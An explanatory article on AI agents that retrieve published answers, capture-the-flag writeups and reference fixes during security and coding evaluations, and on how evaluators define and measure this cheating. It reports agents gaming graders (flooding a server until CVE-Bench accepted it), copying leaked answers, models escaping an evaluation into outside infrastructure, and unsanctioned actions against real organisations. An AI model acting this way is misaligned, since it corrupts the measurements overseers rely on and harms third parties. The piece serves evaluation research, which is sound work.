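# AI agents that look up published answers, writeups and fixes during capability tests

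## What it means for an agent to look up the answer

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or web search. Developers and governments want to know what these agents can do, especially in computer security, where a capable agent could help an attacker. They give the agents hard tasks and count how many each one solves. Sometimes an agent solves a task by finding a solution that somebody else has already published, and the task still counts as solved. Specialists disagree about how much weight to give these successes, partly because real attackers can search the web too.

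*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent runs. The model writes some text, often reasoning followed by a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a page. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes again. This repeats for anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands, until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is the transcript, also called a log, trace or trajectory. Most agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, grade only the final submission, as a pass or a fail. An agent that copied a fix can therefore earn the same pass as one that understood the bug.

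The most careful definitions of this behaviour come from two public bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their definitions are easier to understand once you know where the tasks come from.

### Tests built from solved problems

Designers of security tests borrow heavily from capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. Players get a vulnerable system or a puzzling file and must recover a secret string, the flag, which proves that they solved the challenge. The contests cover cryptography, web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and similar fields. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counts 192 online contests on one tracking site between January and August 2025. Once a contest ends, players and organisers post writeups that explain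 how to solve a challenge and sometimes include the flag. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 40 challenges from four such contests.

Tests of software repair have a similar origin. In SWE-bench Verified and its relatives, an agent must fix a real past bug in an open-source project. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team produces such tasks in bulk. Each task starts from a pull request, a set of changes proposed by a developer, that the project accepted and that is linked to a bug report. The team's software separates the repair from the tests that came with it and restores the code to its state before the repair. It accepts the tests only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The developers' own repair, called the reference fix, usually remains on the project's public page. Unless the builders remove it, the agent's copy of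 the project may also contain the repository history, a record of all changes, including those made after the restored version.

Other tests start from known vulnerabilities. A CVE description is the public entry that identifies and briefly describes such a flaw. In CVE-Bench, as CAISI explains, the agent must write an exploit, code that turns the flaw into an actual effect on a running server, such as creating a particular file. A one-day is a publicly known flaw that the target's owner has not yet patched. An agent can find at least a description of it, and sometimes an analysis or a working exploit. Nobody has published anything about a true zero-day, a flaw that is not yet publicly known, so a designer who wants to measure zero-day skill usually has to take an old flaw and withhold its CVE description.

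People solved all these problems in public before anyone turned them into tests, because an automatic grader needs a right answer to check against and solved problems are the easiest source of one. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this endemic to expert fields such as cybersecurity, where someone has to document the truth publicly before anyone can build a test on it. So an agent often has a hard problem, a search tool and a solution that is easy to find online. Cutting off network access does not always put the answers out of reach. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench solution string from a configuration file accidentally left where they could access it.

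### Cheating, according to CAISI and AISI

Both institutes call this behaviour cheating, but they define the word slightly differently. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines it as exploiting a gap between what an evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task actually works, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". The paper distinguishes two forms. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In solution contamination, it solves the task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to use and that would not be available in the real setting the test imitates. Reading a later fix in the repository history is a clear example of solution contamination, since a programmer working on a live bug has no such fix to read.

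Whether an agent has looked up the answer doesn't depend on its motive. CAISI's November 2025 *Background* to its findings emphasizes the evaluator's intent, so a solution can count as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule and had no way of knowing that the evaluator would object.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* starts its definition of cheating with the model's action. A model cheats when it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules expressly forbid, and so pursues its goal through a shortcut or workaround that the task should not permit. The second half of this definition involves the designers' intentions, but when AISI's staff classify behaviour in their hacking tasks, they check whether the agent left the task's scope or did something the rules prohibit. AISI also applies the label without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

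Judging an agent by scope and rules can give a different result from judging it by whether the measurement was contaminated, as CAISI's old prompts show. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's Cybench instructions never told models not to search for flags or walkthroughs. An agent that searched for them broke no rule, so a judge who went by scope and rules would have to argue that the web was out of scope to fault it. By CAISI's definition, the copied flag is contamination regardless. The old CVE-Bench instructions were too strict. They barred models from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the vulnerable program's source code, as human researchers often do. An agent that downloaded it would have broken a rule without spoiling the measurement.

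The institutes also count different things. CAISI's definition concerns tasks that the agent solved, while AISI reports how often agents try to cheat. The headline of Constantin's July 2026 article on AISI's findings, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, is accurate by AISI's definition. It doesn't imply that the five models' scores were false, because AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of cheating itself, is even less about measurement and more about conduct. Its assignments set expectations of honest work and include planted opportunities to violate them.

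CAISI's definition is more useful for judging what a score is worth, because a copied flag raises the score whether or not anyone forbade copying. Its weakness is that it depends on the evaluator's intent, which outsiders cannot see unless the evaluator writes it down. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark with different intentions and publish scores that look comparable.

### Retrieval, memory and fooled graders

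An agent can also pass without the skill because its underlying model saw the solution during training. Angulo and colleagues compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other with prior access to the answer key. An examiner could not tell the students apart from their scores alone, nor could they tell an agent that remembers a solution from one that searches for it. The two problems have different remedies, however. Test builders can limit memorisation by keeping their tasks private or by writing them after the model's training ended. Neither measure stops an agent from searching the web during the test and finding a solution that has been published by then. Builders also cannot certify in advance that a benchmark is free of retrieval, because retrieval depends on what a particular model does in a particular setup and run.

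A search appears in the transcript as a command and a page, whereas a remembered flag often just turns up in the agent's reasoning. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this difference to sort runs. For each run, they locate the first step at which the agent actually exploits the target and the first place where the flag appears. A flag that comes out of the target after that step counts as a genuine solve, and a flag from an outside source counts as looked up. Human reviewers examined the 127 flags that appeared only in the agent's reasoning and concluded that the agents had derived 115, recalled nine and guessed one. Another had leaked from the run's own context, and the last was unclear.

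Language models judge which step counts as the real exploit. Security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts, and they agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine. The procedure could still miss a tested model that remembers the method of a published solution but not the flag, because the model could carry out the attack step by step and look genuine.

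Grader gaming is easier to distinguish from looking up the answer, at least in principle. Angulo and colleagues propose asking whether the agent changed what it knew about the answer or how the scorer treated an answer that was already fixed. On CVE-Bench, some models flooded a server with junk until it stopped responding. The scoring system accepted this as the required effect, although the models had never used the intended flaw or learned anything about the solution. Real incidents can be harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber evaluation and into outside infrastructure. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the breach had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack had targeted the scorer.

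### How much work the material leaves

Copying a flag and reading a manual are very different kinds of retrieval, and it would be odd to treat them alike. The material an agent finds can be roughly ranked by how much work remains once the agent has it.

| What the agent finds | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The flag itself | Submit it |
| The exact fix for the bug | Copy it into the code and check that it runs |
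| A working public exploit | Adapt it to this target and run it |
| A description of the flaw | Find the flaw in the program, work out how to trigger it, write the exploit |
| A similar problem that someone has solved | Notice the likeness, carry the method over, solve whatever differs |
| General documentation | Everything specific to the task |

Writeups differ in how much work they leave the agent. One that prints the flag gives away the answer, while one that only explains the steps leaves about as much work as a public exploit, or more if it contains no code. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction in their own transcripts, separating agents that copied a flag from agents that read a writeup and used it. They count both as cheating, but not ordinary searching, since human players usually begin a challenge by looking up the relevant class of vulnerability, known techniques and related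 cases.

CAISI draws the line in roughly the same place. It allows documentation, "cheat sheets" for a programming language and FactorDB, an online resource for cryptography challenges. On CVE-Bench, the agent may read the target's source code but may not look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. CVE-Bench includes a description of the flaw in the question, but on a test of whether an agent can discover the flaw unaided, the same description would give away much of the answer. So no kind of information is improper in itself. Angulo and colleagues argue more generally that access to information contaminates a score when it lets the agent succeed by means other than the capability the tester claims to measure.

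Some evidence from outside security suggests that an agent's score depends on what kind of material it finds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. They sorted what the agents found on medical exam questions into three levels of increasing severity: links to pages associated with the benchmark, pages with the question's wording or source but no answer, and pages with the answer. On one multiple-choice set, the agent scored 97.5% on the 324 questions where it found the answer without also finding middle-level pages, 61.7% on the 115 where it found the question but not the answer, and 84.4% on the 934 where it found only links. The 61.7% probably doesn't mean that reading the question's source made the agent worse. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups are equally difficult,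 which looks doubtful here, since an agent may search longest on the questions it finds hardest. The gap between finding the answer and finding only related material is still large.

The awkward cases sit in the lower middle of the ladder. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report one from Poolside, a company that trains coding models. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, involves path tracing, which draws realistic images by simulating the paths light takes through a scene. While exploring the task, the agent searched for similar smaller problems and found smallpt, a path-tracing program, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task, but the task was not a direct copy of it. The agent had therefore found related code through a sensible search, but not the answer.

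Adams and colleagues decline to dismiss this as cheating. They argue that matching a new problem to similar ones that people have already solved is a key skill in software engineering. The definitions do not settle the case either. Nothing in their account suggests that the agent broke a rule, and the search was realistic, since a working programmer could have opened the same website. The judgment therefore depends on what the designers meant to test. Finding smallpt gave the agent a large part of the answer if they wanted to know whether it can write a path tracer from first principles, but the search was part of the job if they wanted to know whether it can get such a program working as an engineer would. It also matters how much the agent took, and somebody would have to compare the submitted program with smallpt to find out, because a list of visited pages does not show this.

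By contrast, another run on the same benchmark involved a search for the answer itself. The task was to extract the moves from a video of someone playing the text adventure *Zork*, and an agent running GPT-5.4 resourcefully searched a speedrunning site for the commands used in that particular playthrough.

### The score as evidence

A score on a hacking test matters because people use it to draw conclusions about the world, for instance that a model could break into systems without expert help. Kirgis and colleagues break this reasoning into links, the first from the score to the capability and the next from the capability to real use. Looking up an answer undermines the first link.

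Looking up the answer can make a pass much weaker evidence of skill, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that agents with a certain skill solve a task 80% of the time, and agents without it 5% of the time. A pass is then 16 times as likely from a skilled agent as from an unskilled one, which makes it strong evidence of skill. Now suppose that a writeup is online and that both kinds of agent find it, and can use it, in half of their runs. Skilled agents then pass 90% of the time and unskilled ones 52.5%, so the ratio drops to about 1.7. If the transcript shows that the agent copied the writeup, and both kinds were equally likely to do so, the ratio is exactly 1, and the pass is no evidence for or against the skill. Because a skilled agent may also copy, an evaluator who simply rescores the run as a failure risks underestimating the model.

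All this assumes that the skill being tested is working out the solution. CAISI's definition of solution contamination requires information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and that would not be available in the real setting. If a bug would not yet have been fixed in the real setting, looking up the fix clearly meets both conditions. Looking up a public exploit for a one-day vulnerability may not meet the second, because a real attacker could download the same exploit. Someone worried about the owners of unpatched servers might then care little about whether the agent derived the attack or looked it up, and more about how much the agent adds to what an attacker with a search engine could already do.

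## Three views on whether a looked-up answer counts

Three pass rates on the same set of tasks make the arguments easier to follow. The sealed pass rate, S, is the share of tasks an agent solves after testers remove outside sources and later repository history. The open pass rate, O, is the share the same agent solves with both available. H is the share a person solves with a search engine but no agent.

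Specialists who hold the validity view think that a looked-up answer voids the result, so they trust S. People who hold the realism view want search in the test because attackers have it, so they trust O. People who hold the uplift view ask how much the agent adds to what an attacker could do anyway. For an attacker who hands the job to the agent, that gain is O minus H. Hardly any institution holds one of these views in its pure form.

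### The validity view

CAISI set out this view in 2025, and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has since applied it to tests of software repair.

1. People use a test score as evidence about work outside the test.
2. Testers build tasks from old, solved problems, but the tasks stand in for new problems that nobody has solved yet.
3. An agent that finds the old solution can pass without using the skill that the testers set out to measure.
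4. Its pass is therefore poor evidence about new problems, and the testers should not count it.

CAISI describes the damage as a loss of external validity, meaning the result may not generalise beyond the test. It also worries about fairness, since scores that include lookups in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. Lookups can also reverse the ranking of models. Jain reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points on one bug-fixing benchmark with the web and repository history open, but trailed it by 4.5 points with both sealed. The open scores would have misled a buyer choosing a model to fix unsolved bugs.

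Jain says Composer's open score on a related benchmark mixed coding ability with access to known fixes, and that Cursor doesn't treat it as reliable. His statement deserves some weight because a company has little to gain from discounting its own best score.

One objection to voiding every run in which an agent looks up the answer is that the agent may have been able to solve the task without it. Voiding all these runs makes a model that searches a lot look weaker than it is, which is a bad mistake in a test for dangerous abilities.

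People who hold the validity view can reply that discarding a run is different from marking it as a failure. CAISI describes both practices. Where rule-breaking is rare, evaluators can find the offending runs and discard them. Where it is common, they can have an automatic judge mark them as failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 60, 20 of them by looking up the answer. An evaluator who fails the 20 reports 40%, while one who discards them reports 40 passes out of 80, or 50%. The agent's true unaided rate could be anywhere from 40%, if it could have solved none of the 20, to 60%, if it could have solved them all. Discarding assumes that the looked-up tasks were about as hard as the others, which is doubtful if agents turn to the web when they get stuck. A sealed rerun measures the unaided rate without that assumption, so the validity view leads to S rather than to a corrected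 version of O.

People who hold the validity view also don't have to oppose search. They object to access that changes what the score means. Jain accepts that some tests are meant to show how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real codebase, and that broad access may be part of such a task. Cursor prefers tasks taken from private projects, where the agent can use its tools much as it would at work and has no public fix to find. On such tasks, O would measure what people who hold the validity view care about.

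### The realism view

AISI deliberately left internet access on in its cyber tests. Its *Incident Report*, published after one of those tests went wrong, explains that AISI wanted conditions that "reflect what a capable human attacker could do".

1. A safety test should estimate what a capable attacker could achieve with the model.
2. Such an attacker has the open internet and would let the agent use it.
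3. Without the internet, an agent may fail for want of a tool or a manual that any attacker could download.
4. A sealed score may therefore understate the danger.

AISI had the developers' safety filters turned off for a similar reason, to find the most a model could do. A tester with that aim has more reason to worry about a score that is too low than one that is too high.

CAISI shares some of this reasoning. It says that full internet access may be necessary for certain tasks, or may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of what a model can do in real use. Adams and colleagues at Poolside similarly call searching the web for context a vital agent capability, and they argue that blocking it would make the test less like the way customers will use the agent. Blocking access is also difficult in practice because many tasks need the network just to begin. In the *Zork* task,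 for example, the agent has to download a video from YouTube.

These premises are good reasons to leave the internet on, but they don't show that a copied flag should count, and most of the institutions that offer them don't think it should. AISI lists searching the internet for solutions among the kinds of cheating it detects. Poolside tried instructing agents in its prompts not to use online solutions or task-specific hints. The same incident report also gives a more modest reason for internet access, which is that the agent needed to download tools. A list of approved sites might be enough for that. CAISI does roughly this, as its coding tests now run fully offline and its cyber tests let the agent install software packages and visit certain approved domains.

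The common position is that the agent should have search but should not use it to find the answer to the test itself. Anyone who wants a copied answer to count in full must also assume that the real target would have a published answer.

The main weakness of the realism view is that the web often holds far more about a test than about a real target. Players publish solutions to contest challenges, but nobody has posted a walkthrough of a particular hospital's network. A score earned on such challenges with web access includes passes that no attacker could repeat against the hospital, so the test fails the realism view's own standard of imitating the attacker's situation.

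Those who think a looked-up answer should count can argue that, for attacks on known vulnerabilities, the test fairly imitates a real attack because an attacker can use the same published material. For everything else, they can argue that searching well is a skill that carries over. An agent that finds an obscure writeup might also find an old manual or a forum post in which an administrator describes the target's software. This second argument is weaker because searching for the name of a famous puzzle and copying the flag is much easier than piecing together scraps about a system that nobody has written up. Success at one is only slight evidence of success at the other.

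Besides affecting what a test measures, open internet access can let agents take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs in the test behind the incident report, and AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

### The uplift view

In this view, the tester asks what the model changes for an attacker. This is usually called marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. It asks how much such models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. The same reasoning can be applied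 to looked-up answers.

1. The danger that a model adds is the harm that would not have happened without it.
2. Attackers without the model already have web search, public exploits and automated hacking tools.
3. An attacker who could have found and used a published answer alone gains little when an agent finds it.
4. Testers should therefore subtract what the attacker could do without the agent and judge the model on the remainder.

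Kapoor and colleagues give an example from biology. Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet, so analysts who don't state their baseline can reach opposite conclusions about the danger. They propose that any analysis of misuse follow six steps: name the threat and the attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies and found that six did not fully cover these steps.

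Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models, and they judged the added risk to be low. That judgment dates from February 2024 and is best read as applying to the models of that time. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Using the same method, they found a considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce than earlier tools had.

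Developers have written similar thinking into their own rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists examples as of October 2025. Amazon asked whether a model gives material uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools. Microsoft considered the gain relative to other available tools and information, including open models. Meta counted a model as critical only if the threat scenario would not happen without that particular model. An agent that finds a public exploit and runs it unchanged might score well on a hacking test and still pass all three checks, depending on how hard the exploit is to find and use.

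Security researchers can do the subtraction with an explicit model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company. It estimates the risk in each scenario twice, first with attackers making no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using it fully, and takes the difference as the marginal risk.

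For hacking tests, the difference O minus H is also better than the ratio O divided by H. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, an agent that raises an attacker's success rate from 40% to 70% has probably done more damage than one that quadruples it from 1% to 4%.

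### Critics of marginal risk

Most critics accept the subtraction but dispute the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With the later baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers succeed 10% of the time with search alone and that five successive models raise this to 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Each model adds only 10 points to the one before it, but the last is 50 points above search alone.

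*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to the frog in slowly heating water and adds that companies use such different baselines that their claims are hard to compare. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises particular concern about open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model but nobody can recall released weights. It rejects using a developer's own previous open release as the baseline, calling this a slippery slope.

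Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but they object to companies measuring it against competitors. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to this comparison in some form. Such a comparison could allow a company to weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can accurately judge a rival's model or its safeguards. They also point out that total risk would stay the same only under certain conditions, for example if harm did not grow with the number of users.

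Even without any drift over time, one developer's marginal risk can look small when the total risk is large. In a forum discussion titled *marginal risk is bs*, a critic estimated that, with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another participant disputed this with an example of three developers with independent chances of 80% each. If those are chances of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. This correction adds to the critic's worry, because all three developers could truthfully call their own contribution small.

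For looked-up answers, the uplift view has a fairly good defence against all this. H is the pass rate of a person with search and no agent, so it belongs with the baselines that exclude modern AI, and last year's models do not raise it. But it is hard to keep AI out of H. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that AI writes more of what people find online. People in a comparison group may also use commercial AI tools after hours. If someone measures H today by giving a volunteer an ordinary search engine, the result may be the pass rate of a person with an AI system.

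Another objection is that an attacker does not necessarily have whatever is public. A given attacker may not find the page, understand it or get the method to work on a different machine. Premise 3 concerns only attackers who could do all that alone, and how many can has to be measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead of speaking loosely of "human uplift studies". It also objects that the word "uplift" makes improvement sound like the expected result. For hacking, H means little until researchers specify which attackers it refers to.

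O minus H compares one attempt by an agent with one attempt by a person, so it also leaves out volume. A person may need a day for each target, while an attacker who can run a thousand copies of an agent may gain a great deal even if O and H are equal. The uplift view can account for this by comparing what the attacker achieves per week or per dollar, but that requires data beyond a table of pass rates.

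### A trial with an internet-only group

Measuring H properly takes a trial, and a large one from biology shows what that involves and how little the result can settle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five laboratory tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the building of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 people had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

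Most of the work in such a design goes into keeping the comparison group from getting unapproved help. The organisers supplied the laptops, blocked every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results, and shut off email and messaging. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

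The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the group with models (5.2%) completed them, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most noticeably in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059). In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

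Too few people finished for a firm answer. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have missed a doubling of the odds of finishing almost two times in three. The results are stronger evidence against a very large effect than for no effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

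On the uplift view, the trial is a reason not to infer danger from a score. Hong and colleagues chose the models because they had done well on biology benchmarks, yet novices using them did little better than novices using a search engine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in handling the materials.

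Applying the 1.4 to hacking would be a mistake, because hackers work on computers, where an agent can do the work itself, while a language model in 2025 could not hold a pipette. Studies of computer-based biology tasks have found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, tabulates earlier research, including a study of 57 novices in which accuracy on computer-based tasks rose 4.16-fold. Its own trial, with 527 red teams, found uplift below its threshold overall and slightly above it for radiological weapons. These results vary too much for a ratio from one field to be a good guide to another.

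Hong and colleagues compared people with an assistant to people without one, whereas O is the agent's pass rate with no human help. O minus H therefore describes an attacker who gives the agent a target and waits. An attacker who steers the agent could do better than O, or worse if they overrule it at the wrong moments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) can separate these cases because it compares four groups: experts, novices without AI, language models alone, and novices with language models. A hacking trial with the same design would show whether delegation or collaboration is the greater danger. Such comparisons are still uncommon. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations of open models do not systematically compare them with existing tools and other models.

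### One set of results, three readings

An example with illustrative numbers shows how far the three readings can diverge. A tester has 100 hacking tasks, 40 of which have published working solutions. The tester runs the agent sealed and then open, and asks an experienced human hacker to try the same tasks with a search engine and no agent.

| | 40 tasks with a published solution | 60 tasks without one | All 100 tasks |
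|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, sealed | 16 | 24 | 40 (S) |
| Agent, open | 38 | 27 | 65 (O) |
| Practised person with search, no agent | 32 | 6 | 38 (H) |
| O minus H | 6 | 21 | 27 |

The agent's score is 40% on the validity view and 65% on the realism view. On the uplift view, the agent adds 27 points to what this person could do, and 21 of those points come from tasks that nobody has solved in public. On the 40 tasks with a public solution, looking it up raised the agent from 16 tasks to 38, but the person finds and uses the solution on 32 of them without the agent. The biggest jump in the agent's score therefore adds little to the danger from this attacker. H should not be subtracted from S, because the person had the web and the agent did not. The difference, 2 points, would make the model look nearly harmless.

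Now suppose the attacker is a novice who can usually find the published solutions but can rarely make them work, and who solves 8 of the 40 tasks with public solutions and none of the other 60. H falls to 8%, and the same agent, with the same scores, now adds 57 points. More than half of that gain, 30 points, comes from tasks with public solutions. The argument that these solutions are already on the internet is therefore fair for the practised hacker but weak for the novice.

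The mix of tasks also matters. Suppose only 10% of real targets have a published solution, and everyone's success rate on each kind of task stays as in the table. The agent's open pass rate then drops from 65% to 50%, and the practised person's from 38% to 17%. The test therefore overstated how often the agent would succeed in the real world, but understated how much it would add over the practised person, which is 33 points rather than 27. S stays at 40% because, in this example, the sealed agent does equally well on both kinds of task.

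### Where the views part

Whether the dispute matters depends on how often agents look answers up. If they almost never do, S and O differ only by what manuals, packages and similar resources contribute, and the validity and realism views give nearly the same number. In the example, S and O differ by 25 points, and 22 of those come from the tasks with published solutions.

How often an agent looks up answers does not show whether it could have derived them. The agent in the example might look up the solutions to all 38 published tasks it passes in the open run, even though it can solve 16 of the 40 published tasks without help. Two testers who hold the validity view can therefore report different scores for the same model. One who reads the transcripts and counts every lookup as a failure reports 27%, while one who runs a sealed test reports 40%.

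Another question is whether the agent looked up the hard part of the task. If finding a flaw is most of the work, an agent that reads the flaw's location in a CVE description has skipped most of the work, and the person who found the flaw deserves most of the credit for the pass. If writing a reliable exploit is harder, an agent that starts from the description has still shown a good deal of skill. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that access to information is not the main obstacle to a biological attack, and the popularity of YouTube among Hong's novices also suggests this. If so, even a verbatim copy of the published method may help an attacker only a little.

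The choice between the validity and realism views depends on whether real targets have published answers. If nobody has fixed a bug or written about a network, the realism view gives no reason to count a copied solution. But when a server is unpatched and its flaw is well known, it is hard to justify excluding a copied exploit under the validity view. The uplift view also depends on whether published answers exist, because they raise both O and H by amounts that vary with the attacker.

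All of this assumes that testers can tell a retrieved solution from a derived one. A transcript may show that an agent opened a writeup, but it cannot show what the agent would have done without it. Sealing the test does show this, but it may also remove packages and manuals that the agent would have at work. Jain raises the harder problem that as models get better at recognising tests, they may change their behaviour in subtler ways that neither a sealed history nor a blocked network will fix. A sealed score would then measure how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

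## Answers and capture-the-flag writeups found online

How often agents look up answers varies widely from test to test. In one large set of hacking runs, fewer than one flag in a hundred came from an outside source. In another, copying may account for half of the solved tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions and the age of the tasks. The effect on scores is easiest to measure on question-and-answer benchmarks, because researchers can block the website that has the answers and ask the same questions again.

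### Exam questions

Scale AI, an outside evaluator of AI models, made the first systematic measurement. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three web-searching agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning rather than search. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects, SimpleQA asks for short facts, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Copies of all three are on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The official copies of HLE and GPQA require permission to open, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies with the answers included.

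Han and colleagues logged every page that the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any of those pages was on Hugging Face and had the benchmark's name in its address. By this count, the agents found a copy of the benchmark while answering about 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA questions. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of HLE, and submitted that one instead.

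On HLE, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another's was about 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has since written in its background material on cheating that blocking Hugging Face decreased performance by about 15%, without mentioning that the drop applied only to the contaminated questions. Perplexity's Sonar Pro agent had 84 such questions on HLE, a benchmark of 2,500 questions. Losing 15 points of accuracy on those 84 would mean about 13 fewer correct answers, which is half a point on the whole benchmark. Han and colleagues also found only modest drops in whole-benchmark scores from blocking Hugging Face. They argue that small drops still matter at the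 top of a ranking, where one OpenAI model led another on HLE by 2.2 points.

Search itself mattered far more. On HLE, the agent Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high with search as without it. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages published before the benchmark came out, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those without search. Much of the useful material therefore existed before the benchmark did and can't be a copy of it. Some of the rest may be copies or discussions on other websites, which a check limited to Hugging Face misses. However, the date filter relied on each page's metadata, so it may have let some newer pages through.

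The 3% figure is also specific to certain products as they were in the spring of 2025. In the same project, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. Han and colleagues suspect that these agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a software update could remove the limitation that kept these agents from the leak.

Wang and colleagues looked at more than one website. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent, on six sets of medical questions and had a language model check whether the pages the agent opened contained the answer. The table shows the share of questions for which the agent found the answer, calculated from their counts, and its accuracy with search off and on.

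| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets5op | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical part | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

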